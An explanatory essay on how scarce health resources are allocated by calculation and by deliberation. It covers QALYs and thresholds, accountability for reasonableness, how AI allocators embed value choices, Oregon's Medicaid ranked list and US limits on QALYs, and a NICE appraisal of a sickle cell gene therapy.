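# Combining Quantitative Optimization with Deliberative Judgment When AI Allocates Scarce Resources

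## How scarce goods are allocated by calculation and by judgment

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured evaluation of a treatment or device to advise whether a health system should pay for it. Many countries have a public body that does this, the best known being England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service. Analysts estimate what a treatment costs and how much health it adds, and a committee then weighs that estimate against the quality of the evidence, fairness, and the views of patients and the public. Other institutions allocate donor organs, subsidized housing or donated food, and some of them rely on AI allocators, which are systems that predict, score or optimize to recommend who receives a scarce good. A formula with a dozen coefficients that ranks a transplant waiting list counts as one, so an AI allocator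 need not be a language model.

All of these institutions have more claims on their budget or supply than they can meet, so some people go without. Those people have names on a transplant list, but in a health budget they are mostly anonymous. A new cancer drug has identifiable patients, with doctors, charities and a manufacturer to speak for them. The money for it comes out of other services, perhaps community nursing or hip surgery, and the people who end up worse off may never learn why. Anthony Culyer, a health economist at the University of York, wrote in a 2009 briefing for the Office of Health Economics (OHE) that not knowing who these people are is no reason to think them less worthy or less in need.

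### Cost per QALY

Comparing a cancer drug with a hip operation requires a common unit of health. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life multiplied by a weight for health quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The weight typically comes from a questionnaire. When Culyer wrote, NICE preferred the EQ-5D, which described a patient's health under five headings with three levels each. A preset formula then turned the answers into a single number.

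Suppose that patients on current care live for ten years at a weight of 0.6, which makes 6 QALYs. A new treatment does not lengthen their lives but raises the weight to 0.8, which makes 8. The gain is 2 QALYs. If the treatment costs £60,000 more than current care, the sum is short:

cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current care) = £60,000 ÷ 2 = £30,000

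Both halves of that fraction are differences from current care, so the result depends heavily on what current care is. Sacristán, Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2020), in *Some reflections on the use of inappropriate comparators in CEA*, show how large this effect can be, using invented numbers. One treatment costs $30,000 and yields 0.8 QALYs, while the old drug it would replace costs $12,000 and yields 0.7. The cost per QALY gained is $180,000. Another treatment costs $90,000 and also yields 0.8 QALYs, but the care it would replace already costs $88,000 and yields 0.7, so its cost per QALY gained is only $20,000. A body that paid up to $50,000 per QALY would accept the $90,000 treatment and reject the $30,000 one, even though both give patients the same health. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the $90,000 treatment looks like good value only because an earlier decision funded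 care that was almost as expensive.

### Threshold and opportunity cost

Whether £30,000 per QALY is good value depends on what else the money could buy. Culyer (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness thresholds in health care*, explains this by picturing treatments and programs as books on a shelf. A book's height is the health it produces per pound, and its thickness is its total cost. To get the most health from the budget, a buyer arranges the books from tallest to shortest and buys from the left until the money runs out.

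Take a budget of £10 million and four programs, the last of which is the treatment above, given to 50 patients:

| Program | Total cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | £4 million | 800 | £5,000 |
| Hip surgery | £3 million | 200 | £15,000 |
| Heart drug | £3 million | 150 | £20,000 |
| New treatment | £3 million | 100 | £30,000 |

The budget covers the top three rows and buys 1,150 QALYs. The last program to fit costs £20,000 per QALY. This figure is the threshold, the highest cost per QALY that a body normally judges good value. If the health system adopts the new treatment anyway, the least damaging program to drop is the heart drug. This swap gains 100 QALYs and loses 150, so for each patient who gains 2 QALYs, other patients lose 3. Those 3 QALYs are the opportunity cost, the health that other, usually unidentified, patients lose when money is spent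 on one treatment instead of another. The ranking maximizes total health because replacing any funded program with an unfunded one moves money to where it buys less health.

The new treatment works, and the only reason to refuse it is that other uses of the money do more good. The threshold depends on the budget, not just on the treatment or on a view about what a life is worth. If the budget rose to £13 million, the new treatment would fit, and the threshold would be £30,000.

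In practice, no health system has a full ranking of treatments. Instead, an HTA body sets a threshold and tests new treatments against it one at a time. NICE's range was £20,000 to £30,000 when Culyer wrote in 2009, and the proper level is disputed. As Sacristán and colleagues note, this shortcut gives the same answers as the full ranking only if the threshold implies the same total spending as the actual budget. If the threshold is too high, each approval either adds to spending or displaces better care. Two Canadian economists, Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni, called such rules "a prescription for uncontrolled growth in expenditures", and Schlander (2020) takes up their warning in *HTA Agencies Need Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes*.

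Real health systems also don't choose programs strictly by how much health they produce for the money. They inherit programs funded decades ago on thin evidence, and a hospital that has to find savings may not cut its least productive service. Culyer points out that, awkwardly, a more wasteful system can justify a higher cost-effectiveness threshold, because it is likely to lose less health when something new displaces part of what it already funds.

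### What the ranking assumes

Some of the assumptions behind the ranking are technical. Culyer assumes that decisions fall within a single accounting period and that each program is equally effective for everyone who receives it. A body making real decisions can relax the second assumption by splitting a program into subgroups. The ranking also works only if the buyer can scale programs up or down. Suppose a buyer has £10 million and can choose from three all-or-nothing programs. One costs £6 million and yields 600 QALYs, and the other two cost £5 million and yield 450 each. The first has the lowest cost per QALY, but buying it leaves £4 million unspent, while buying the other two would yield 900 QALYs. Optimization software handles this problem easily by comparing whole packages of programs.

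Two further assumptions are moral, and software does not help with them: total health is the only goal, and a QALY counts the same whoever gets it. Schlander disputes both. If a treatment's social value is strictly proportional to the number of people it helps, patients with very rare diseases will almost never qualify, because a manufacturer has to recover its development costs from a few buyers. Schlander cites a growing literature in which members of the public say they want to share resources with such patients, and to favor people who start out severely ill, even when the treatments are poor value by the usual test.

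That evidence shows that QALY maximization doesn't describe what people want, but they might want something different after meeting the patients who lose care because of the exception, and surveys rarely make those patients vivid. Culyer objected in 2009 that special treatment for people near death, or with one particular disease, takes care away from others who merited it, sometimes only because the first group had better access to the media. The evidence and the objection don't refute each other, but a health system still has to choose, and HTA bodies leave much of that choice to committees.

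### Assessment, appraisal and deliberation

HTA bodies divide their work into assessment, the technical analysis of evidence, and appraisal, in which a committee considers that analysis and decides what to recommend. In the running example, assessment produces the £30,000 figure and a range of uncertainty around it. During appraisal, the committee asks whether the trial patients resemble those in ordinary clinics, whether the questionnaire missed something that matters to patients, and whether this group has a special claim.

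The calculation itself depends on judgment. Somebody has to pick the comparator and the outcome measure before the analysis begins, and the choice of outcome measure is partly a social value judgment, a judgment about what society should favor that evidence alone cannot settle. Schlander also sees a mismatch at NICE: the assessment reports are highly codified and mostly about cost-effectiveness, while the committee is supposed to consider much more. Its members therefore get a precise number for cost-effectiveness but only loose descriptions of the other considerations.

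Even a strict rule leaves room for judgment. Culyer wrote in 2009 that Ontario's drug committee applied a threshold of 50,000 Canadian dollars per QALY fairly rigidly, but someone still had to decide whether to believe a manufacturer's claim that its drug fell below the threshold.

People use the word "deliberation" loosely for any process with a human in it. In the OHE briefing, Culyer uses it for a process in which the people who share responsibility for a decision exchange reasons and may change their minds. Culyer separates this from three things often confused with it: algorithms, consultation and commenting. An algorithm is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs into an outcome in fixed steps; the QALY is one. In consultation, officials collect views from many people and carry them to a body that decides without them, as Oregon did before a state commission ranked treatments for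 its public insurance program. Commenting involves people even less, since they only write in about a draft. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* (Oortwijn, Husereau and colleagues, 2022), a report by a joint task force of two professional societies, makes a similar distinction. It says that most HTA bodies already ask stakeholders for their views, but that deliberation requires open discussion among participants.

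Culyer, who helped invent a precursor of the QALY in 1971, objects to algorithms that replace discussion, not to calculation itself. An algorithm runs in one direction, and the people using it learn nothing from each other along the way. Worse, it "conceals extensive conclusions that have already been reached". The coefficients don't show the disputes about values and about weak data behind them, so an outsider with a lot at stake sees only the result.

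The other part of Culyer's case concerns evidence, which comes in kinds that do not add up by themselves:

- Context-free scientific evidence is about what holds anywhere, such as a randomized trial showing that a drug lowers blood pressure.
- Context-sensitive scientific evidence uses equally systematic methods to study a particular setting: what the drug would cost this health system, whether its clinics have the staff to give it, what patients think of it.
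- Colloquial evidence is everything else that people bring to the table, including professional experience, political judgment, habit and lobbying.

A committee considering a drug might have a trial showing that it works, a costing study that puts it just under the threshold, and a nurse who says half her patients stop taking it because of nausea. A formula fixed in advance can't take account of the nurse's remark. The committee can ask her how many patients she means, check whether the trial recorded dropouts, and then decide how far to trust the costing, but it can also give a persuasive anecdote far too much weight.

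That last risk is serious. Culyer mentions group polarization, in which some groups talk themselves into more extreme positions, often when a forceful member speaks early. Oortwijn and colleagues add social pressure to conform and unequal power among members, and they warn that the benefits may not justify the cost and delay. Culyer's main claim is that deliberation raises the chance of a good decision, but he describes this as a conjecture. The results of tests of it matter a great deal for any proposal to put committees in charge of software. At the seminar behind the briefing, Jack Dowie argued nearly the reverse, that the best collective decisions may come from disagreement and contest rather than consensus, with web software gathering and combining people's inputs impersonally.

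### Accountability for reasonableness

Even when a committee deliberates well, its members and the people affected will still disagree about values. Why should the losers accept the outcome? The most influential answer in health care comes from the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin.

*Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* (Daniels, 1998) describes several unsolved moral problems in allocation. One is how much extra priority the sickest patients should get. Another is when small benefits to many people may outweigh large benefits to a few. A thousand people gaining 1 QALY each and fifty people gaining 20 each produce the same total, so pure maximization ranks them equally. A third problem is the conflict between best outcomes and fair chances. Suppose Alice and Betty need the same donor heart. They are the same age, have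 waited equally long, and will each die within about a week without it. With it, Alice can expect to live 2 years and Betty 20. Maximization gives the heart to Betty, but Alice objects that 2 years is a lot to her and asks for a lottery.

Daniels had informally polled groups of students and health professionals on cases like these. A very small minority always favored the sickest, and another very small minority always maximized total benefit. The rest fell somewhere in between and differed widely over how much benefit they would give up to help the worst off. Although these were classroom polls rather than formal surveys, the disagreement is not hard to reproduce.

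Daniels thinks the QALY cannot be repaired by measuring the public's views and building them in as moral weights so that planners can go back to calculating. If people's answers vary because their moral outlooks differ, averaging them begs the question. Voting has a similar weakness. A majority vote is fair enough when a group can buy only one flavor of ice cream, because the outvoted lose only a treat. But a vote on who should live involves moral convictions, which are beliefs about what is right. The majority may be mistaken, and it may be acting on reasons that the minority regards as irrelevant.

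So Daniels falls back on procedure. People who cannot agree on how to rank two patients may still agree on which considerations are fair to bring up. If the decision rests only on those, the losing side can see that the majority acted for reasons it also recognizes, even if it would have balanced them differently. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, adds some history to the argument: several countries had set up national commissions to write down principles for rationing, and the principles reportedly turned out too general and unclear to use. The standard that Daniels and Sabin proposed, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

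- Publicity: the body makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that all parties can accept as relevant to meeting people's varied needs with limited resources.
- Appeals: there is a way to challenge a decision and to have it revised in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

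Publicity informs people, and it also creates a record of reasons that works like case law, because anyone can use it to check whether the body treats like cases alike. The appeals condition resembles what researchers on automated decisions call contestability, which means that affected people have a working way to challenge an output or rule and have it changed.

Two committees could meet all four conditions and still give the heart to different women because, as Daniels accepts, parties can agree on which reasons are relevant but weigh them differently. A fair process also does not make every outcome permissible. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update written a decade later, Daniels and Sabin (2008) hold the process to wider requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination.

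Daniels and Sabin report that their framework helped shape NICE's thinking about social value judgments. In a 2009 briefing, Culyer thought NICE was probably right to believe its processes were in line with the framework, but he also said that its committees hardly ever reported how they had resolved their doubts and conflicts, which left later committees nothing to learn from. Schlander, drawing on two of his own studies from 2007 and 2008, is more critical. He found that NICE fell short on every condition examined, citing confidential company data, economic models that outsiders could not inspect, narrow grounds for appeal and uninformative minutes. The studies are old and one looked at a single appraisal, so they are poor evidence about NICE today, but they are better evidence that a body can sincerely adopt the four conditions and still fail to meet them in the details.

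### How an AI allocator works

An AI allocator typically predicts an outcome for each candidate, combines the predictions and other facts into a score, and then ranks the candidates or searches for the best overall assignment within the available capacity. If Alice and Betty both need the only available heart, a model fitted to the records of past patients estimates how long each woman would live with it. A formula converts that estimate into points, perhaps adding more for time spent waiting, and the woman with the higher score gets the heart. With dozens of organs and hundreds of candidates, the software might instead look for the set of matches with the highest total score that respects blood groups and travel times.

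Designers make value choices in each of these steps, and several of them look like engineering.

The first step is to choose which outcome to predict. A model can predict how long a patient would live after a transplant, or how many years the transplant would add compared with going without. Someone who would survive for years on medication does well on the first measure and badly on the second. Both are legitimate to predict, and comparing their accuracy doesn't show which one should determine a patient's place in the queue.

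The time horizon also affects the comparison, and it may be set simply by how many years the records cover. With the same prognoses, Alice and Betty tie if the model counts survival only up to one year. Betty leads by 5 years to 2 if it counts up to five years, and by 20 to 2 if there is no cut-off.

A weight is the number that sets how much one consideration counts against others in a score. In a changed version of the story, Alice has waited four years longer than Betty, and each predicted year of life earns one point. With the five-year horizon, Alice wins if a year of waiting is worth more than 0.75 points, since 2 + (4 × 0.75) = 5. With no cut-off, a year of waiting must be worth more than 4.5 points for her to win. So a committee that debated the weight for waiting time but left the horizon to the statisticians might have settled much less than it thought.

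The final step adds constraints, such as a maximum distance for transporting an organ or a minimum share for some group of patients. A large enough advantage elsewhere can make up for a low score on a weighted item, but nothing can make up for violating a constraint. Giving the organ to the top scorer is also a choice. It leaves Alice with no chance, whereas a coin toss would give her one in two. The philosopher Dan Brock suggested giving patients chances in proportion to their expected benefit, which Daniels illustrates by giving Alice one side of a ten-sided die. A programmer could implement this lottery in a few minutes, but whether Alice should have the chance is one of Daniels's unsolved problems.

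An allocator's predictions roughly correspond to assessment in HTA, and the choice of target, horizon, weights and constraints corresponds to appraisal. But an HTA committee sees the estimate for a particular treatment before it decides, while the people who set an allocator's weights finish before any particular patient arrives. The software then applies their conclusions to every patient, often within hours and without anyone discussing the case. Culyer's worry about conclusions hidden inside an algorithm therefore applies more strongly here than to the QALY, which a committee sees before anyone acts on it.

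That makes exceptions, the rules for when a person may override the score, matter a great deal. No model's inputs describe every patient well, and a doctor may know something about Alice that the records don't contain. Patients like her have no remedy if the exceptions are too narrow, but if they are generous, places start to go to the patients whose doctors write the most persuasive letters.

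## Oregon Medicaid's ranked list and US legal limits on the QALY

Around 1990, Oregon tried to put Culyer's bookshelf into practice in Medicaid, the insurance program for poor Americans that each state runs partly with federal money. Oregon set out to rank almost every medical treatment by cost per QALY and to pay for treatments in that order until the money ran out. The state's own commissioners rejected the first list, and the federal government rejected the second.

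At Congress's request, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the plan. Its *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) explains the ranking down to the individual weights, and Oregonians still cite it in arguments. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, Terdal (2024) presented the evaluation and the federal refusal letter to state legislators as reasons for a ban.

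Oregon's plan grew out of a dispute over transplants. In 1987 the legislature stopped Medicaid from paying for them and meant to spend the money on prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. A seven-year-old boy with leukemia died while his family was still trying to raise $100,000 for a transplant. His case drew wide publicity, but nobody could identify the particular women and children the money was meant to help.

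A 1989 law then extended Medicaid to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. To afford this, the state would cover fewer services instead of fewer people. An 11-member commission of health professionals and consumers would rank the services, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to pay. Legislators could not change the order, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state.

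### The formula and its inputs

The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis with removal of the appendix. For its first list, in May 1990, it used this formula:

priority score = cost of treatment ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)

Net benefit is the average gain in quality weight compared with no treatment, so the score is a cost per QALY. A lower score means a higher rank.

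One pair that OTA worked through was surgery for a child with chronic middle-ear infection. Clinicians estimated how children would be doing after five years:

| State after five years | Quality weight | Without surgery | With surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
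| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |

Multiplying each weight by its percentage and adding up the products gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The commission assumed that the benefit would last 69 years, for a total of 16.63 QALYs. The surgery cost $1,500, so the score was about $90 per QALY.

These inputs may be unreliable. The formula applies outcomes at five years to a whole lifetime, and more than half of the net benefit comes from the estimate that surgery cuts deaths from 15 percent to 1 percent. Most pairs had no published studies, so the clinicians relied on their experience. OTA found that the studies that did exist sometimes contradicted the clinicians' estimates.

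The quality weights came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregon residents. Interviewers asked them to imagine living permanently with various symptoms and limitations, and to rate each from 0, as bad as death, to 100, good health. On a scale where full health is 1, needing a walker or a self-propelled wheelchair lowered the average rating by 0.373. Being overweight or having acne lowered it by 0.215, nearly twice the 0.114 for losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma. More than a third of the responses were inconsistent.

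The commission also consulted the public, in Culyer's sense of the term, by holding 12 public hearings and having a nonprofit organization run 47 community meetings. About 1,000 people came to the community meetings, roughly two-thirds of them health care workers. They watched a slide show, filled in a questionnaire about hypothetical cases, and discussed which values should guide the ranking. Everyone agreed that preventive care was essential.

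### Why the commissioners rejected the first list

DiPrete and Coffman recall that the first list went against the judgment of every commissioner, physician or not. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, ranked above costlier treatments for very serious ones. The most famous pair comes from an article by the physician David Hadorn, *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth ranked just above removing an inflamed appendix:

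| Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Duration | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38 | 0.08 | 4 years | 0.32 | $119 |
| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 years | 46.56 | $123 |

Part of the trouble was bad data. If a tooth cap had cost $40, it would have ranked below the appendectomy, and a ranking that changes over two dollars isn't very reliable. In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) give a broader reason for distrust. They compared Oregon's lists with published cost-effectiveness estimates, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, so although the list was built on a cost-effectiveness formula, it had essentially no relation to cost-effectiveness as other researchers had measured it.

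Better data would not have removed the other problem, which is that the formula adds up small benefits without limit, so some number of capped teeth always outweighs a life. On the commission's figures, an appendectomy produces as many QALYs as about 146 tooth caps, whatever either one costs. If the true benefit of a cap were a tenth as large, it would take about 1,460 caps. The formula does count importance through net benefit, which is twelve times as large for the appendectomy as for the tooth cap, so DiPrete and Coffman were not quite right to conclude that such an analysis can gauge the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. But the formula sets no limit on how far a low price can make up for a small benefit.

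Hadorn blamed the clash on what the ethicist Albert Jonsen had called the rule of rescue. Jonsen had taken part in technology assessments and noticed that people accepted efficiency as a guide to treatments that improve life, but would not refuse a life-saving treatment for inefficiency alone. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, quotes Jonsen's worry that the imperative to rescue grows into "a compulsion, more instinctive than rational". Hadorn's version of the rule is that people "cannot stand idly by when an identified person's life is visibly threatened" and effective help is available.

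*Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* (März, Holm and Schlander, 2021) reviews arguments about whether the rule of rescue, the instinct to save identified people in danger, should set policy. Orr and Wolff object that a policy's future patients are all statistical, so it has no identified victims. Lübbe replies that policy decisions determine in advance what a doctor can do at the bedside. Cookson and colleagues think that applying the rule to policy introduces irrationality, while McKie and Richardson see social value in people's belief that they live in a humane society. Largent and Pearson accept some spending on rescue, provided that decision-makers also consider its opportunity cost.

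The rule of rescue isn't needed to explain the appendectomy case, though. Someone who doesn't care whether patients are identifiable can still think that one death is worse than 146 bad teeth. This is Daniels's problem of weighing small benefits to many people against large benefits to a few.

### Categories, then moves by hand

The commission gave up the formula and sorted its pairs, 709 in the end, into 17 categories. The top category was acute fatal conditions for which treatment prevents death and brings full recovery, followed by maternity care. The bottom category was treatments that make little or no difference, such as drugs for viral warts. To rank the categories, each commissioner scored them from 1 to 10 on their value to society, their value to a person at risk of needing the service, and how essential they were to a basic package. The commissioners then compared, discussed and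 revised their scores. Within each category, they ranked pairs by net benefit, without dividing by cost. Finally, they went through the whole list line by line and moved any pair that seemed misplaced.

Commission staff estimated that the last step had moved about a quarter of the pairs, but OTA compared the positions before and after and found that 53 percent had moved at least 25 lines and 24 percent at least 100. The legislature chose to fund the first 587 lines, and the moves put 30 pairs above that cutoff and 30 below it. Some of these moves were plain corrections. Treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure in people with advanced liver disease, had started at line 166 because of its category. Many clinicians regard the condition as untreatable, and the commissioners moved it down to line 606.

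OTA concluded that the commissioners' judgments about how to order the categories and which pairs to move had determined the final ranking much more than the net benefit figures. Cost had little influence, with more than half of the expensive pairs in the top half of the list. Even so, Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between the 1991 list and published cost-effectiveness. The commissioners' judgment matched cost-effectiveness, the formula's own standard, better than the formula did, perhaps because they could recognize absurd estimates. The correlation is modest, though, and covers only treatments with published estimates.

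Neither method could correct for how coarse the pairs were. In just over half of them, the treatment was described only as "medical therapy" or "medical and surgical therapy". A patient with an excellent outlook could go untreated because the average for the pair was poor, while someone with a much worse outlook got treatment under a different pair.

In 2006 the commission returned to a formula, this time with its members' judgments built in. They sorted services into nine categories, each with a weight: 100 for maternity and newborn care, 75 for managing chronic disease, 65 for comfort care, 40 for treating fatal conditions, and 1 for care of no consequence. The formula combined this weight with scores for lost healthy life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of the patients, and multiplied by how well the treatment works. Cost only broke ties. Acute fatal conditions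 had headed the 1991 list, but fatal conditions now carried a lower weight than comfort care. But reordering treatments well above the funding line doesn't change what patients get, and DiPrete and Coffman expected the unfunded services to stay virtually the same if the budget did.

### The federal refusal

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 Louis Sullivan, head of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), refused it. In an analysis that Terdal reproduces, his department found considerable evidence that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less. That conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

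The telephone survey was the main evidence. The commission itself had noticed that people who had never had a health problem rated it as worse than did people who had, and the department cited Hadorn, among others, on this bias. Oregon's lawyers said the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. But by the state's own statistics, replacing the survey's answers with a flat value of 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161.

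The department also objected to some of the commissioners' manual changes to the ranking, because the commissioners had justified them by "quality of life" and "ability to function". It questioned why the list funded liver transplants for most cirrhosis (line 366) but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol (line 690), and could find no medical reason for the difference.

According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal position left only two permissible factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The letter itself was less strict, allowing any neutral factor that did not take disability into account or particularly exclude disabled people. The commission removed the survey data and relied more on its members' collective judgment. They still applied much of what they had heard from the public, but now from memory and impression. This was an odd result for an anti-discrimination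 ruling, because nobody can test a commissioner's impressions the way anyone could test the survey weights, by swapping in 0.5.

The federal government approved a revised plan in March 1993, and the list took effect for physical and dental care in February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

### Do quality weights devalue disabled people's lives?

Suppose Dana and Eli have the same fatal infection, and a treatment costing $800,000 would give either of them 20 more years. Dana would live those years in full health. Eli uses a wheelchair and will go on using it. With the weight from Oregon's survey, each of Eli's years counts as 0.627:

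- Dana gains 20 QALYs, at $40,000 per QALY.
- Eli gains 12.54 QALYs, at about $63,800 per QALY.

A body with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY would treat Dana and let Eli die because Eli uses a wheelchair, even though the disability has nothing to do with the infection. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since a person who has the bad luck to be disabled then has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment because of the disability.

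One reply is that HTA bodies don't normally compare Dana with Eli. They judge a treatment for everyone with the condition, so both would get it or neither would. That reply works for an infection but not for a drug that extends the lives of people with muscular dystrophy. Their disease is itself disabling, so each year the drug adds counts for less, and the drug looks less cost-effective for all of them.

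Another reply is to take the weights from disabled people. If wheelchair users rated their health at 0.85, Eli would gain 17 QALYs at about $47,000 each and would get the treatment. But a higher weight also reduces the measured benefit of treatments that restore function. Enabling Eli to walk would gain 0.373 QALYs a year with the survey's weight but only 0.15 with the wheelchair users' weight. OTA noted that there was no national consensus on whether the average person's values should count for more than those of people who use a lot of health care, such as disabled people.

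Counting only years of life would treat Dana and Eli alike. It would also assign no value to treatments that relieve pain or improve mobility without extending life, and many disabled people want such treatments.

### The equal-value measure and ICER's public votes

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private nonprofit in Boston that assesses the value of new drugs, publishes the cost per "equal value of life years gained" alongside cost per QALY as a compromise. Each year that a treatment adds to a patient's life counts as about 0.85, roughly the average weight for the US population, regardless of who the patient is. Improvements in quality during years the patient would have lived anyway still count as they do in the QALY. By this measure, Dana and Eli would each gain 17 units, at about $47,000 per unit.

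The equal-value measure ignores differences in quality of life during the added years. Suppose two drugs for the same disease each add ten years of life, one with a quality-of-life weight of 0.4 and the other with a weight of 0.8. The first drug yields 4 QALYs and the second yields 8. Both score 8.5 on the equal-value measure, though any patient would choose the second. Publishing both measures shows readers when the choice of measure affects the result, but someone still has to decide which one to act on.

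ICER was founded by Steven Pearson, who argued with Largent as his co-author that rescue must be weighed against its opportunity cost. It presents its findings to independent councils of clinicians, researchers and patient advocates, who meet in public and hear from patients and manufacturers. Council members vote on whether the evidence shows a benefit over existing care, how much weight to give considerations that the cost-effectiveness model leaves out, and whether the treatment has low, intermediate or high long-term value at its price. The votes are not binding, but insurers can use them when negotiating prices. Daniels's worry about outvoted minorities therefore has less force than it would for a body that decides coverage. A split vote also shows outsiders that the council disagreed, which a single agreed recommendation can hide, but they still have to infer each member's reasons from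 the discussion.

### Federal law since 2010

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a dollars-per-QALY figure "as a threshold to determine coverage, reimbursement, or incentive programs" (quoted in a comment letter by the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America [AAFA], 2023). The ban extends to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. A related ban covers the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments. The Medicare clause does not apply to private insurers, ICER or state Medicaid programs.

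The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, and the first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. Officials must consider how a drug compares with its alternatives, but they may not use comparative research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending anyone else's. The act does not specify a measure to replace the QALY. Officials start from the price of the alternatives and use their judgment to adjust it for clinical benefit, without a published weight for each benefit.

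A broader restriction took effect in July 2024 with HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule for organizations that receive federal money. The Alliance for Aging Research (2023) had argued that banning only the QALY would allow similar methods with the same discriminatory effects. According to Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act*, the rule bars organizations from denying someone a service, or giving them an unequal opportunity to get it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending disabled people's lives. Other uses of value assessment remain legal. The rule applies directly to Eli's case. It seems to allow QALYs for comparing treatments that only improve function, and probably the equal-value measure too.

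In February 2024, the House of Representatives went further and passed a bill to bar QALYs from federal health programs, but it did not pass the Senate.

Oregon's funding line is also ending, for a different reason. When federal officials renewed the state's permission in 2022, they required Oregon to follow the ordinary Medicaid rules on the amount, duration and scope of benefits by January 1, 2027. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that federal officials had confirmed in January 2026 that the state can no longer deny care because of a treatment's position on the list. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) sets out the transition. In 2026, the state funded 470 of the list's 641 lines. From 2027, the list will serve only as a guide to whether a treatment is medically necessary for a particular condition, and patients will be able to appeal when the state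 or a health plan refuses a covered service. The state expects the newly covered treatments to raise its payments to health plans by 0.7 percent.

The funding line on Oregon's list saved little money, despite the argument it caused. In 2007 DiPrete and Coffman reported that covering the funded part of the list cost about 90 percent as much as covering all of it. Much of the expensive care ranked high, and the program always paid for diagnosis. Some serious, treatable conditions ranked just above the line, and federal officials were reluctant to let the state stop covering them. When revenue fell, Oregon had to tighten eligibility and reduce payments to providers, which the 1989 law had aimed to avoid.

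## A NICE committee appraises a gene therapy for sickle cell disease

Oregon's commissioners ranked hundreds of treatments at once, but NICE normally appraises one new treatment at a time. It publishes much of its reasoning. Between June 2023 and February 2025, it appraised exagamglogene autotemcel (exa-cel, brand name Casgevy), a gene therapy for severe sickle cell disease. Its committee twice declined to recommend the treatment, then recommended it on condition that the manufacturer, Vertex, collect more evidence.

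In sickle cell disease, an inherited mutation makes red blood cells bend into a sickle shape and block blood vessels. The blockages cause unpredictable attacks of severe pain, known as crises, and gradually damage organs. A stem cell transplant can cure the disease, but only about 15 percent of patients have a suitable donor. Exa-cel is a gene therapy that uses the patient's own stem cells, so it doesn't require a donor. Technicians edit a gene in these cells so the body makes more fetal hemoglobin, which stops red blood cells from sickling. After chemotherapy, the patient gets the edited cells back in a single infusion. NICE's final draft guidance gives a list price of £1,651,000.

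### Who acts and who can object

The Department of Health and Social Care asked NICE for guidance. NICE began with a scope, which sets out the patients, comparators and outcomes to consider. The later steps are in NICE's list of documents for the appraisal and the papers from each meeting:

| Date | Step | Who acts | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Final scope | NICE | Companies, patient groups and professional bodies, by commenting on a draft |
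| By early 2024 | Evidence and economic model | Vertex | Warwick Evidence, the external assessment group that reviews the submission for NICE |
| 14 February 2024 | First meeting | Committee | Vertex, Warwick Evidence, patient and clinical experts, in person |
| 14 March 2024 | Draft guidance: no | Committee | Anyone, in writing, until 11 April |
| 8 May 2024 | Second meeting: still no | Committee | Vertex, with a revised model |
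| 10 October 2024 | Third meeting | Committee | Vertex and Warwick Evidence, on complications and severity |
| 31 January 2025 | Final draft: yes, with conditions | Committee | Stakeholders, by appeal |
| 26 February 2025 | Final guidance | NICE | Anyone with legal standing, in court |

The committee normally handles treatments for very rare diseases. It took this case because of scheduling and capacity. It applied NICE's ordinary rules and borrowed members from the ordinary appraisal committees. Committee members come from the health service, universities, industry and the public. They are advisers, not NICE staff, and a member with a conflict of interest has to leave the appraisal.

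The first meeting had three parts, according to NICE's slides for February 2024. The committee first went through the disease, the trial and the main issues in public. The public then left, and Vertex, Warwick Evidence, the experts and NHS England stayed to argue over the details. Finally, the committee met alone to settle its assumptions, look at the cost-effectiveness results and decide. Patient experts could therefore answer questions and correct mistakes, but they took no part in the decision.

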